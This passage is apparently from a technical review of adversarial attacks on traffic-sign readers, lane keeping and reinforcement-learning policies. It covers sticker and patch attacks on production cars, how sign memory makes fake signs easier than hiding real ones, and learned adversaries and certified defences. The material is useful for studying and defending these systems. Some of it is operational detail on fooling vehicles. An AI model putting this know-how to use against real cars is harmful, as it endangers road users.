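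The best-known demonstration is in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by the computer security company McAfee. The company's researchers put four stickers, computed to fool their own classifier, on a 35 mph sign. Two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye camera systems read the sign as 85. The researchers then removed stickers to find out when the error would stop, but it still occurred with only a two-inch (5 cm) strip of black tape extending the middle bar of the 3. With the taped sign in view, one car's cruise control began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before the car reached that speed.

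The attack succeeded at the system level because it changed the car's speed as well as its display. However, it depended on the first version of Tesla's cruise control and on the driver tapping the lever twice to engage it. A 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera read the sign correctly, though McAfee called that testing very limited and the whole project "highly academic at this time". MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph, which does not fit with the driver having braked early.

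It is also debatable whether the tape counts as an adversarial perturbation. The researchers arrived at it by simplifying a computed pattern, but the taped 3 looks somewhat like an 8. A Mobileye spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that a person would misread the sign too. McAfee says many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it, but this does not show which number they read.

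Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked an unnamed new car of the 2021 model year. The car could read only speed limit signs, so they altered a sign with a limit of 40. One version was meant to hide the sign from the car, and another to make the car mistake it for a different sign. The dashboard normally shows the limit once the car has passed the sign, but it did not show 40 after the car passed either altered version.

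Jia and colleagues give more detailed figures for YOLO v5, the detector they had used to compute the patterns. In a road test at 20 to 30 km/h, the hiding pattern worked in 96.48% of 824 frames. A different pattern, meant to make the detector report a speed limit sign where there was none, worked in 60.48% of 630 frames. They concluded that hiding a sign is easier than faking one, because hiding only requires removing the sign's features, while faking requires imitating them.

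### Four car models and three published attacks

An attack that succeeds on one car does not show how common the weakness is, so Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025). All four were from leading brands in the United States. They estimate that the sign readers in these cars represent at least a third of those sold in the country in 2023.

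The researchers focused on hiding attacks and picked the three that earlier work had shown to transfer between models in the physical world: RP2, the method behind the stop-sign stickers; SIB, a method from 2019; and the method of Jia and colleagues. They computed each attack on both YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and for a 25 mph sign, which gave six attack versions for each sign. Not every car read both signs, so there were five pairings of car and sign and 30 combinations in total.

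They drove each combination past the car's camera three times at 5 mph (8 km/h), outdoors on sunny afternoons. An attack failed if the dashboard displayed the correct sign.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect. In the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, it worked in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. That car's stop-sign function was easier to fool with a transferred pattern than the academic detectors researchers usually test. No attack hid the 25 mph sign from any car, so Jia and colleagues' result for a speed limit sign did not carry over to these car models.

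Wang and colleagues reported their findings to the manufacturers but did not name the vulnerable car. Their published list of five models includes one they did not test, so that readers cannot work out exactly which models they tested.

Three runs are too few to say much about any single combination. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row one time in 20. Taken together, the 84 failed runs are stronger evidence. If all 28 combinations had the same success rate, it would probably be below 4%. The rates may differ, but these results would be unlikely if the attacks usually worked.

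Two features of the comparison may exaggerate the drop from 51.6%. First, the researchers rebuilt the attacks themselves. RP2 and SIB had originally targeted older versions of YOLO, and a weaker copy would succeed less often. Second, the original figures are for academic detectors, usually scored frame by frame, while the new figure counts whole drives past a sign, and this second difference turned out to matter a great deal.

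### Signs that stay in memory

To find out why there were so many failures, Wang and colleagues showed a car a stop sign for one second, hid it, and waited 60 seconds. The car still had the sign in memory. They call this spatial memorisation, and they found it in three of the four cars. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until they are no longer needed, for example because the car has passed that location. This is useful because a sign often leaves the camera's view before the car reaches it.

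When a system remembers the signs it detects, hiding a sign from it becomes harder and faking one becomes easier. A pattern that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the system could detect and store the sign, whereas a pattern that fakes one has to work only once.

To turn this into a measure of success, Wang and colleagues divide the approach to a sign into short stretches. Each is as long as the distance the car covers in the minimum time that the system needs to store a sign. If there are *m* stretches and the outcomes are independent, the chances of success for a whole drive are:

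$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{m}h_i \qquad\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-a_i)$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that the hiding pattern works in stretch *i*, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that the system detects the fake sign there. With ten stretches, the same rate of success in each leads to very different results:

| Success in each stretch | Hiding a sign | Faking a sign |
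|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | about 100% |
| 99% | 90% | about 100% |

An attack that hides a real sign nine times out of ten fails in most drives, while a fake sign that the system detects one time in ten usually succeeds.

In practice, an attack's results in different frames are not independent, because consecutive frames look alike and many patterns work only within a certain range of distances. The talk by Wang and colleagues gives a simple example in which both attacks always fail in the far stretch of the approach and always work in the near one. Each attack therefore succeeds in 50% of frames. If the system remembers signs, however, the hiding attack succeeds in 0% of drives, because the system has already stored the sign by the time the pattern starts to work, while the fake sign succeeds in 100%.

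This reverses the conclusion that Jia and colleagues drew from their frame counts. If their success rates of 96.48% for hiding and 60.48% for faking applied independently to each of ten stretches of a drive, hiding would succeed in all ten stretches in about 70% of drives, and faking would succeed in at least one stretch in more than 99.9%.

This kind of memory also changes what the 2017 dispute about stop signs implies for cars. Lu and colleagues relied on the car reading the sign correctly in most frames, but a car with this memory needs far fewer correct readings. The posters of Eykholt and colleagues hid a stop sign from YOLO in 72.5% of outdoor frames. If a poster had that chance of hiding the sign in each of ten independent stretches of the approach, it would hide the sign throughout the approach in only 4% of drives. The signs that Chen and colleagues made in 2018 would succeed far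 more often if the system needs more than one frame to store a sign, because the detector recognised them as stop signs in only one of 1,217 frames.

When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks in this way, the success rate of even white-box attacks on academic models fell from about 56% under the usual scoring to 6.6% or less. Some refinements that had appeared to raise the success rate by more than 20 percentage points raised it by about one.

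Nobody in the road tests had white-box access to the cars. These figures show that even with full access to a model, existing attacks scored low once the score took memory into account. However, their designers had not tried to defeat a memory. Expectation over transformation, the method behind most of these patterns, maximises average success, so it can produce a pattern that fails at a few distances. An attacker who knew about the memory would instead optimise for the distance at which the pattern works worst. The published attacks' low scores are therefore not an upper limit on what a white-box attacker could do.

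Driving speed also affects whether an attack succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that a system can read a sign from 30 metres away and needs half a second to store it. At 5 mph, the approach lasts about 27 half-seconds, and a pattern with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each one hides it throughout the approach in 6% of drives. At 45 mph, the approach lasts about three half-seconds, and the pattern succeeds in 73% of drives. Testing at 5 mph therefore made hiding attacks less likely to succeed, and the same patterns might do better at ordinary road speeds. Fake signs become less effective at higher speeds because the system has fewer chances to detect them. If it has a 10% chance of detecting a fake in each half-second, the fake succeeds in 94% of drives at 5 mph and 27% at 45 mph.

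### Fake signs

If the reasoning about memory is correct, showing production cars fake signs should work much more often than hiding real ones. A later experiment by a group that included two of the same researchers supports this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a text-to-image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art but that a detector labels as a road sign. They tested two cars from leading brands, with the picture either straight ahead or to one side, and drove past ten times in each scenario. Between runs, they moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a sign that was not there, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing.

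Memory is probably not the whole explanation, because the new pictures also transfer better. In tests on image files, they fooled eight detectors 82.7% of the time on average. SIB's fake stop sign fooled its target detector 98.6% of the time, but fooled the same eight detectors only 17.0% of the time on average. Ma and colleagues did not test the older fakes on the two cars, so the effects of better pictures and memory are hard to separate.

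The pictures seem to work because detectors and people rely on different features of a sign. When the researchers generated stop-sign pictures without the word "STOP", people identified them as stop signs in only 19% of answers, while the detector did so in 82% of cases. In a separate survey of 121 people, 21% took the finished pictures for real signs, compared with 90% for an actual stop sign. The pictures were still conspicuous, though, as only 41% thought they were likely to see such an image in daily life.

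A false sign on the dashboard does not necessarily lead to a dangerous manoeuvre. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where the car stopped for their fake stop sign in all ten runs and never for the older fakes. The older fakes fooled the detector only at close range, too late to affect the car's decision. A single detection may be enough to put a sign on the display, but it has to come early enough to affect the driving.

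Defences against these pictures can do more harm than the attack. The researchers tried three that search the camera image for suspicious patches. The most effective still let 44% of attacks through and cut detection of genuine signs to 4%. Another left 97% of genuine signs detectable, but 83% of attacks still succeeded.

UC Irvine (2025), where most of the researchers worked, announced the four-car study by emphasising that cheap stickers could make cars ignore signs or brake for no reason. The announcement left out how rarely the hiding attacks had worked. It did report the asymmetry between hiding and faking signs, quoting Ningfei Wang as saying that memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

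### Malicious use on public roads

Three general web searches found no case of someone using an adversarial sign to harm road users. They led to entries in two public collections of AI incidents, including three in the AI Incident Database that describe demonstrations by researchers. One covers the McAfee test. Another is IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), about the stop-sign stickers. The third, *Tesla Autopilot’s Lane Recognition Allegedly Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, concerns research by a laboratory of the Chinese company Tencent.

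The other collection, which belongs to the OECD, contains two real errors on the road. *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020) describes an accidental case in which a Tesla slowed down and stopped because of a restaurant's roadside logo. *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) describes a deliberate trick. Jason Carr, who makes online videos, wore a T-shirt with an ordinary picture of a stop sign, not an optimised pattern, and driverless taxis stopped for him. Neither incident caused harm. The OECD's summaries are AI-generated, so their details may be unreliable.

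The searches did not query either database directly. They also did not cover crash reports held by the American road-safety regulator, court and police records, the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, or a systematic sample of recent news. An attack could also go unrecognized, because an investigator might mistake a sticker on a sign for vandalism and a sudden stop for an ordinary fault.

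Attackers may have had little reason to try such attacks. In 2020, Steve Povolny of McAfee told Fortune that malicious use was "quite improbable" until cars became truly autonomous, and he hoped that manufacturers would have fixed such flaws by then. His reasoning no longer applies on every road, because Waymo's driverless taxis were already providing more than 150,000 rides a week when UC Irvine made its announcement in March 2025. But stopping one of them may not require an adversarial pattern, since a plain picture of a stop sign was enough in Arizona.

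## Reinforcement-learning policies with perturbed observations

Reinforcement learning trains networks, called policies, that choose actions themselves, whereas a traffic-sign reader only outputs a label that other software acts on. The policy receives a numerical reward after each action, and training adjusts it to maximize the total over an episode, such as a whole game. The reward a policy loses under attack therefore directly measures the drop in system-level success.

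### Attacks on game-playing policies

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies that play four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each policy sees the last four frames as greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, a total of 28,224 values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The researchers trained the policies with three algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The other two, TRPO and A3C, train policies that output a probability for each action.

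The fast gradient sign method requires a correct label, which game frames don't have. Huang and colleagues assumed that a well-trained policy's preferred action is correct and used it as the label, so the loss measures how far the output has moved from that action. DQN's chosen action usually stays the same when the pixels change slightly, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. To compute the attack, they therefore converted DQN's reward estimates into probabilities, but left the policy itself unchanged.

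They compared three kinds of budget, where η is the perturbation and *n* is the number of inputs:

$$\lVert\eta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \lVert\eta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon\sqrt{n} \qquad\qquad \lVert\eta\rVert_1 \le \varepsilon n$$

The ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel. The ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and the ℓ1 budget limits the sum of their absolute values, so both let the attacker concentrate the changes on the pixels that most affect the policy. With ε = 0.001, the ℓ1 budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixel values from black to white. In one Pong example, an ℓ1 attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball.

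All the policies were vulnerable, and in many cases an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more. For the same ε, ℓ1 attacks lowered scores the most. Policies trained with DQN were easier to fool than the others, though this comparison used at most three networks per game and algorithm.

A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so rounding would erase it if the altered frame were saved as an ordinary image file. The attacker has to change the pixel values inside the program, after it has read the frame. Larger changes that survive rounding also work. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) changed each pixel by up to one full brightness step, using ten steps of projected gradient descent. This attack lowered a DQN policy's Pong score from 21, the best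 possible, to −21, the worst.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether perturbations computed on one policy transfer to another, trained either with the same algorithm from a different random start or with a different algorithm. The attacks became weaker as the attacker knew less about the target. For most games, though, even perturbations computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm lowered the score substantially, especially at larger budgets. ℓ1 attacks lost little of their effect for most combinations of game and algorithm.

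### How errors build up in a loop

These scores combine the effects of thousands of perturbed frames. A simple model shows how small errors in single actions can add up. Let *e*(*t*) be the error at step *t*, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane:

$$e(t+1) = a\,e(t) + d(t), \qquad |d(t)| \le K\varepsilon$$

The number *a* is the fraction of the existing error that remains after one step of the policy's normal corrections, and *d*(*t*) is the new error that the perturbation adds. *K* is the policy's sensitivity, the largest error that a perturbation of size 1 can add in one step. If the error starts at zero, applying the rule repeatedly gives:

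$$e(t) = d(t-1) + a\,d(t-2) + a^2 d(t-3) + \dots + a^{t-1} d(0)$$

Suppose *a* = 0.95, so the policy removes 5% of the error at every step. If the attacker adds the same *d* each time, the error approaches *d*(1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = *d*/(1 − 0.95) = 20*d*. Independent random errors partly cancel because their variances add. If each has a standard deviation of *s*, the standard deviation of the total approaches *s*/√(1 − 0.95²), or about 3.2*s*.

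If *a* = 1.05, the loop enlarges errors, as when a pole starts to tip over and the controller pushes back too weakly. After 50 steps, a constant *d* produces an error of *d*(1.05⁵⁰ − 1)/0.05, or about 209*d*.

| Error added at each step | *a* = 0.95, long run | *a* = 1.05, after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Constant *d* | 20*d* | 209*d* |
| Independent random errors, standard deviation *s* | 3.2*s* | 36*s* |
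| *d* on the first of every ten steps, otherwise nothing | at most 2.5*d* | 26*d* |
| *d* with alternating sign | 0.5*d* | 5*d* |

The damage therefore depends on how sensitive the policy is, how long the perturbation keeps the same direction, and how stable the control loop is. An unstable loop can cause even a fairly insensitive policy to fail, whereas a quite sensitive policy can still be safe if its loop quickly removes errors.

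An attacker's advantages over random noise also multiply. In the toy model of a 224-by-224-pixel image, the chosen perturbation had 388 times the effect of a typical random one. If that model's output were a steering command in a loop with *a* = 0.95, holding the direction constant would multiply that advantage by 20/3.2, to about 2,400.

Stability also determines whether the error shrinks or grows after the attack stops. The remaining error halves about every 14 steps with *a* = 0.95 and doubles about every 14 steps with *a* = 1.05. A real robot can show both behaviours, because it may be able to correct a small tilt but not a large one, so an attacker only needs to tilt it past the point where it can recover.

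### Persistence and timing

In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) used Pong to separate the effect of a perturbation's persistence from how often the attacker computes a new one. With ε = 0.001, perturbing only every tenth frame had little effect. When they computed a new perturbation every tenth frame but kept applying it to the frames in between, the attack worked as well as one with a new perturbation for every frame. The linear model predicts a similar difference between occasional and sustained pushes, although Pong isn't a linear system. The result favors attackers in the physical world, since a printed pattern stays in view without recalculation.

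Kos and Song also found that the same error does more harm at some moments than at others, an effect not included in the model. A3C trains a second output that estimates future reward. Kos and Song attacked only when this estimate was high, meaning the policy was close to scoring. They perturbed about 120 frames per episode, roughly as many as in their attacks on every tenth frame, but did far more damage.

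Random noise had to be much larger than the gradient attack's perturbation to have a comparable effect. The gradient attack succeeded at 0.001 per pixel, while random noise of up to 0.02 hardly affected the policy and noise of up to 0.05 severely reduced its score.

### A decision process with an adversary

The attacks described so far are designed to change the next action, which isn't the same as causing the greatest loss over an episode. To define the worst case, Zhang and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process in their 2020 paper. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a reward function *R*, the probabilities *p* of moving from one state to the next, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. The new version adds, for each state *s*, a set *B*(*s*) of all the false observations the adversary may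 show the policy there.

At every step, the adversary picks an observation *ŝ* from the set *B*(*s*), and the policy π chooses an action based on *ŝ*. The next state depends on that action and the true state *s*. A false GPS reading, for example, affects a car's position only by changing how the policy steers. Changing the robot's mass or the friction of the floor, as domain randomisation does, is different because it alters the physical dynamics directly.

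For a fixed policy, the value of a state under the worst adversary satisfies this equation:

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\tilde V(s')\Big]$$

The policy uses *ŝ*, while the reward and the next state *s′* depend on *s*. The last term makes the adversary account for later losses, so it may accept a harmless-looking action now if that leads to a state where the next false observation does more damage.

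The equation has the same form as the one for an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and Zhang and colleagues proved that the most damaging adversary is the solution to such a problem. For the adversary, the fixed policy is part of the environment. The adversary observes the true state, its action is the false observation it gives the policy, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. An attacker can therefore use any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train a second network that chooses the false observations.

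Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, train an adversary to perturb the observations a policy receives. Their method doesn't need the policy's gradients, but the attacker must be able to run the policy many times and see the true states and rewards, which usually requires a simulator and a copy of the policy. Shi and colleagues later used learned adversaries against the controller of a real walking robot.

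The 2021 paper also includes an example without a neural network. An agent follows a lookup table to reach a target on a small grid with traps. The adversary may report any cell next to the agent's true position, which is enough to make the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. The policy is perfect when the observations are true, so a badly behaved network can't be the cause. A policy that remembered earlier observations and actions almost cancelled the attack, because this history helps to determine the agent's true position.

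When an adversary perturbs observations, there may be no policy that is at least as good as every other in all states, as there is in an ordinary decision process. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues constructed a three-state example in which, under the worst adversary, a policy has to do worse in one state to do better in another. In the same example, the policy that is best without an attack receives no reward under attack, while a policy that acts at random receives some, because it ignores observations and so cannot be misled by false ones.

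### Making policies less sensitive

The 2020 paper also bounds the loss. For any policy π, the reward that the worst adversary can take away is at most:

$$\alpha \,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

*D<sub>TV</sub>* is the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of actions when the policy receives the false observation instead of the true one. If a false observation barely changes the policy's action probabilities, the policy can't lose much reward.

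As a guarantee, the bound is weak. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, α is about 19,800 times the largest single reward. The total discounted reward can never vary by more than 200 times that reward, so the bound says something useful only if no allowed observation shifts the action probabilities by more than about 1%. Its main use is to suggest what to train for. Zhang and colleagues added a smoothness penalty to the training loss. For a policy whose actions follow a normal distribution with mean μ(*s*) and covariance Σ, the penalty is:

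$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

For each state the policy visits in training, the inner maximization finds the allowed observation that changes the average action most, and training then reduces that change. The penalty lowers *K* in the error model.

Ordinary adversarial training had done badly in the same tests. When the researchers attacked a simulated one-legged hopper during half of its training steps, it later scored 174 in tests without any attack, compared with 3,168 after normal training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general reason for such failures. An image classifier under attack still receives the correct label for every image, but perturbations to a policy compound over an episode, so a strong attack can make the task impossible and leave the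 policy nothing to learn from. The policy also learns little from a weak attack.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues kept the penalty, gave the policy a memory, and alternated between training the policy and training a learned adversary, so that the attack grew stronger along with the policy. The table shows average scores for four simulated bodies. The budget is the largest change allowed to any sensor reading after rescaling, and the last two columns give the score under the strongest of six kinds of attack.

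| Body | Budget | Normal training, no attack | Normal training, random noise | Normal training, learned adversary | Smoothness penalty, strongest attack | All three measures, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 | 1,076 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 | 2,908 | 3,239 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 | 2,511 | 3,765 |
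| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 | 3,028 | 4,806 |

Random noise lowered the normally trained policies' scores by 7% to 34%, while the learned adversary lowered them by at least 75%. The negative scores mean the body moved in the wrong direction. Earlier attacks had mostly made the Ant and the HalfCheetah stop.

The defences help a lot but don't remove the problem. Even with all three measures, the strongest attack lowered the score by 16% to 46% compared with the same policy without an attack. The smoothness penalty can also lower the score when there is no attack. With the penalty alone, the HalfCheetah scored 3,632 in that setting, about half its normal score, probably because the penalty also makes the policy react less to accurate readings.

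*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites Korkmaz (2023), which found that even robustly trained Atari policies were vulnerable in certain directions that do not depend on the policy.

Training with random noise may offer some protection if the noise is large enough. Kos and Song retrained their Pong policy with noise of up to 0.05 or 0.1 per pixel, and it then withstood some single-step gradient attacks with budgets between 0.001 and 0.01. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training digit classifiers with noise only as large as the attack hardly helped. Kos and Song tested no other type of attack, called their results preliminary, and warned that slower, stronger attacks might still succeed.

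### What a certificate can guarantee

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given budget can push performance below a stated level. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) certified a policy's total reward using randomised smoothing, a method originally developed for classifiers. They add fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each observation before passing it to the policy.

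Suppose the noisy policy reaches some target, such as winning the game, with probability *p* when nobody attacks it. Let *B* be the attacker's budget for the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Then the policy still reaches the target with at least this probability:

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. A policy that wins 99% of its games without an attack will win at least 91% under attack if *B* equals σ, at least 63% if *B* is twice σ, and at least 25% if *B* is three times σ.

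The bound holds because noise makes true and altered observations hard to tell apart. If the attacker's change is small compared with the noise, the policy could easily have seen the same observations without an attack, so outcomes that were likely remain likely. The proof for classifiers doesn't carry over directly, because an attacker who watches an episode can adapt each change to what has happened so far. Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound still holds against such an attacker. In the worst case, the attacker does as well by putting the total allowed change into a single number in the first observation.

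This certificate covers the total reward, so individual actions may change as long as the total stays high. On a one-point version of Pong and on Cartpole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, the smoothed policy's guaranteed average score was higher than the score an undefended policy reached under attack. But the guarantees did not scale to a full game of Pong.

*Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) notes that an attacker who can make a change of size ε at each of *H* steps has a total budget of *B* = ε√*H*. An attack that changes every pixel of an 84-by-84 frame by one brightness level, or 1/255, has a size of 84/255, or about 0.33, per frame and about 3.3 over 100 frames. To keep *B* at twice the noise's standard deviation σ, σ would have to be about 1.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Few policies could still play with that much noise. A patch is even harder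 to certify against, because the large changes inside it use up the budget in very few frames.

Later work has improved the bounds without removing this limit. *CROP* (2021) certifies single actions as well as total reward. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes the bound on average reward directly by solving an optimisation problem. Sun and colleagues found that earlier smoothed policies scored poorly even without an attack, and that these policies seemed robust partly because the attacks ignored the added noise. When they adapted the attack to the noise, one of their own smoothed policies scored 6.6 in the game Freeway, compared with 32.0 under the standard attack and 34.0 without an attack.

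They also trained policies to cope with the noise, some with an extra network that removes it. Across three Atari games, with each pixel changed by up to 0.05, their best policy kept a measured but not guaranteed normalised score of 0.735 under one standard type of attack, compared with about 0.21 for the best earlier robust policies.

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, trained policies specifically for a larger certificate and up to doubled the guaranteed reward. They say a trade-off remains, with the guaranteed reward quickly falling to zero as the perturbation budget grows. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, found that training a policy to avoid risk usually raises its guaranteed performance, especially for larger budgets, until the policy becomes too cautious.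 Their tests used standard simulated tasks and a problem about when to replace a machine, which are very different from controlling a car or a robot in traffic.

### Who can change a robot's observations?

Adam Gleave, who studies attacks on reinforcement learning, doubts that attacks that perturb a policy's observations are a realistic threat. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* quotes Gleave as "a bit skeptical of them being a threat". On Daniel Filan's podcast, Gleave argued that an attacker can't normally add arbitrary noise to a robot's sensor, and that anyone with that much control would have much easier ways to break the robot.

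In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed a different attack, in which the attacker controls only another agent in the victim's environment. Such an attacker can change what the victim observes only by acting, just as a pedestrian can't edit the pixels in a car's camera but can change what it sees by moving. They tested the attack in simulated two-player games between robots, in which each player observes the positions of the other's joints. The victims had learned by self-play, practising against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million time steps against a fixed victim, without access to its weights.

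In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner was reacting to what it saw by replacing its view of the opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. With this change, the runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games, though it did worse than before against a normal blocker. Unusual behavior alone doesn't explain the adversarial blocker's success, because blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games against the runner with normal sight.

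This is also evidence that varied training can leave gaps, since self-play exposes a policy to many opponents that are trying to beat it, yet it had not covered these odd postures. Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but when the researchers trained a new adversary against the improved runner, it won at least as often as the first. The new adversary had to trip the runner physically, however, so the extra training may have removed the runner's weakness to confusing postures. Gleave acknowledged to Filan that the victims were far from the strongest systems of the time, and expected policies that plan several moves ahead to be harder to fool.

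The attack was less successful in sumo matches between four-legged robots than between humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the four-legged attacker controls only 15 of the numbers its opponent observes, while the humanoid attacker controls 24. But Gleave also told Filan that the four-legged bodies are more stable, which makes the cause hard to identify. In the error model, a more stable body has a smaller *a*, so the same wrong action does less harm.

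Gleave's objection is strongest against attacks like the 0.001 change in Atari frames, which require access to the program itself. It is weaker against using an adversary as a test, because real sensors make errors, and Zhang and colleagues intended their adversary partly as a model of the worst measurement error a robot might encounter. The objection also doesn't apply to printed patterns, which need no access to the software, but most of the theory doesn't cover these patterns either because it allows only small changes. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) still assumes that the designer knows a limit on the perturbation's size during training, and excludes changes to a scene's meaning that exceed that limit.

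## Lane keeping and distance estimation under printed patterns

Lane-keeping systems estimate where the lane lines run, and many obstacle-avoidance systems estimate how far away objects are. These estimates are positions rather than labels, and steering and braking use them directly. An attacker therefore has to shift the estimated line or distance far enough, and for long enough, to change the car's motion.

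### Stickers at an intersection

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla Model S running 2018 software. The researchers had broken into the car's Autopilot computer, so they could feed altered images to its lane detector and read the result. Repeating the finished road test would not require that access.

The researchers first tried to hide a real lane line. In image files, heavy noise around the line made the detector miss it, while lighter noise had almost no effect. On a real road, patches around the left line removed it from the car's display, but they thought a driver would notice even the smallest patches that worked. They judged the detector robust and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

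The researchers then tested whether a network that detects damaged lane lines would also detect a line in marks that barely resemble one. When they added three tiny squares to an image, the detector reported a lane line with high confidence. On the road, they put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection. The car, which was steering itself, treated the stickers as the continuation of its right-hand lane line. Halfway across, it misidentified the real left-hand line on the far side as its right-hand line and drove into the oncoming lane.

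The car failed at its task, but the researchers don't report the number of runs or a success rate. They also don't describe any search for where to place the square stickers, so these may be closer to forged road markings than to an adversarial perturbation. The project's clearest example of a searched perturbation was a barely visible change to an image that raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82 and started the windscreen wipers.

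Tesla replied that the lane test is "not a real-world concern given that a driver can easily override Autopilot", and Tencent Keen Security Lab published the reply with its summary. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, did praise the researchers' "solid work" (The Register, 2019). Experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* considered the test outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. Tesla's argument holds only if the driver has time to react, which the Tencent researchers did not measure.

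### A patch that changes the car's path

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked OpenPilot, an open-source lane-centring system that owners can add to more than 80 car models. They counted an attack as successful only if it pushed the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard. With typical American lanes and vehicles, the car has to move 0.735 metres sideways to leave its lane on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road.

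OpenPilot finds the lane lines with a neural network, plans a path midway between them and steers along it. It turns the steering wheel by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. If an attack fools the network on a single frame, the wheel can turn by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives. At 45 mph (72 km/h), this moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres, so fooling the network on one frame has practically no effect on the car.

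The attack has to keep pushing in the same direction, as in the error-accumulation model for perturbed policies. A rough calculation shows how quickly the deviation then grows. Suppose the steering wheel turns steadily at a rate *r*, in radians per second, while the car travels at speed *v*. If *L* is the distance between the axles and *k* is the steering ratio (how far the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels), the car's sideways movement after time *t* is about:

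$$y(t) \approx \frac{v^2\, r\, t^3}{6\,L\,k}$$

At 45 mph, a car whose steering wheel turns at the maximum rate OpenPilot allows is 9 centimetres off course after half a second and 73 centimetres after a full second. These figures assume axles 2.7 metres apart and a steering ratio of 15.

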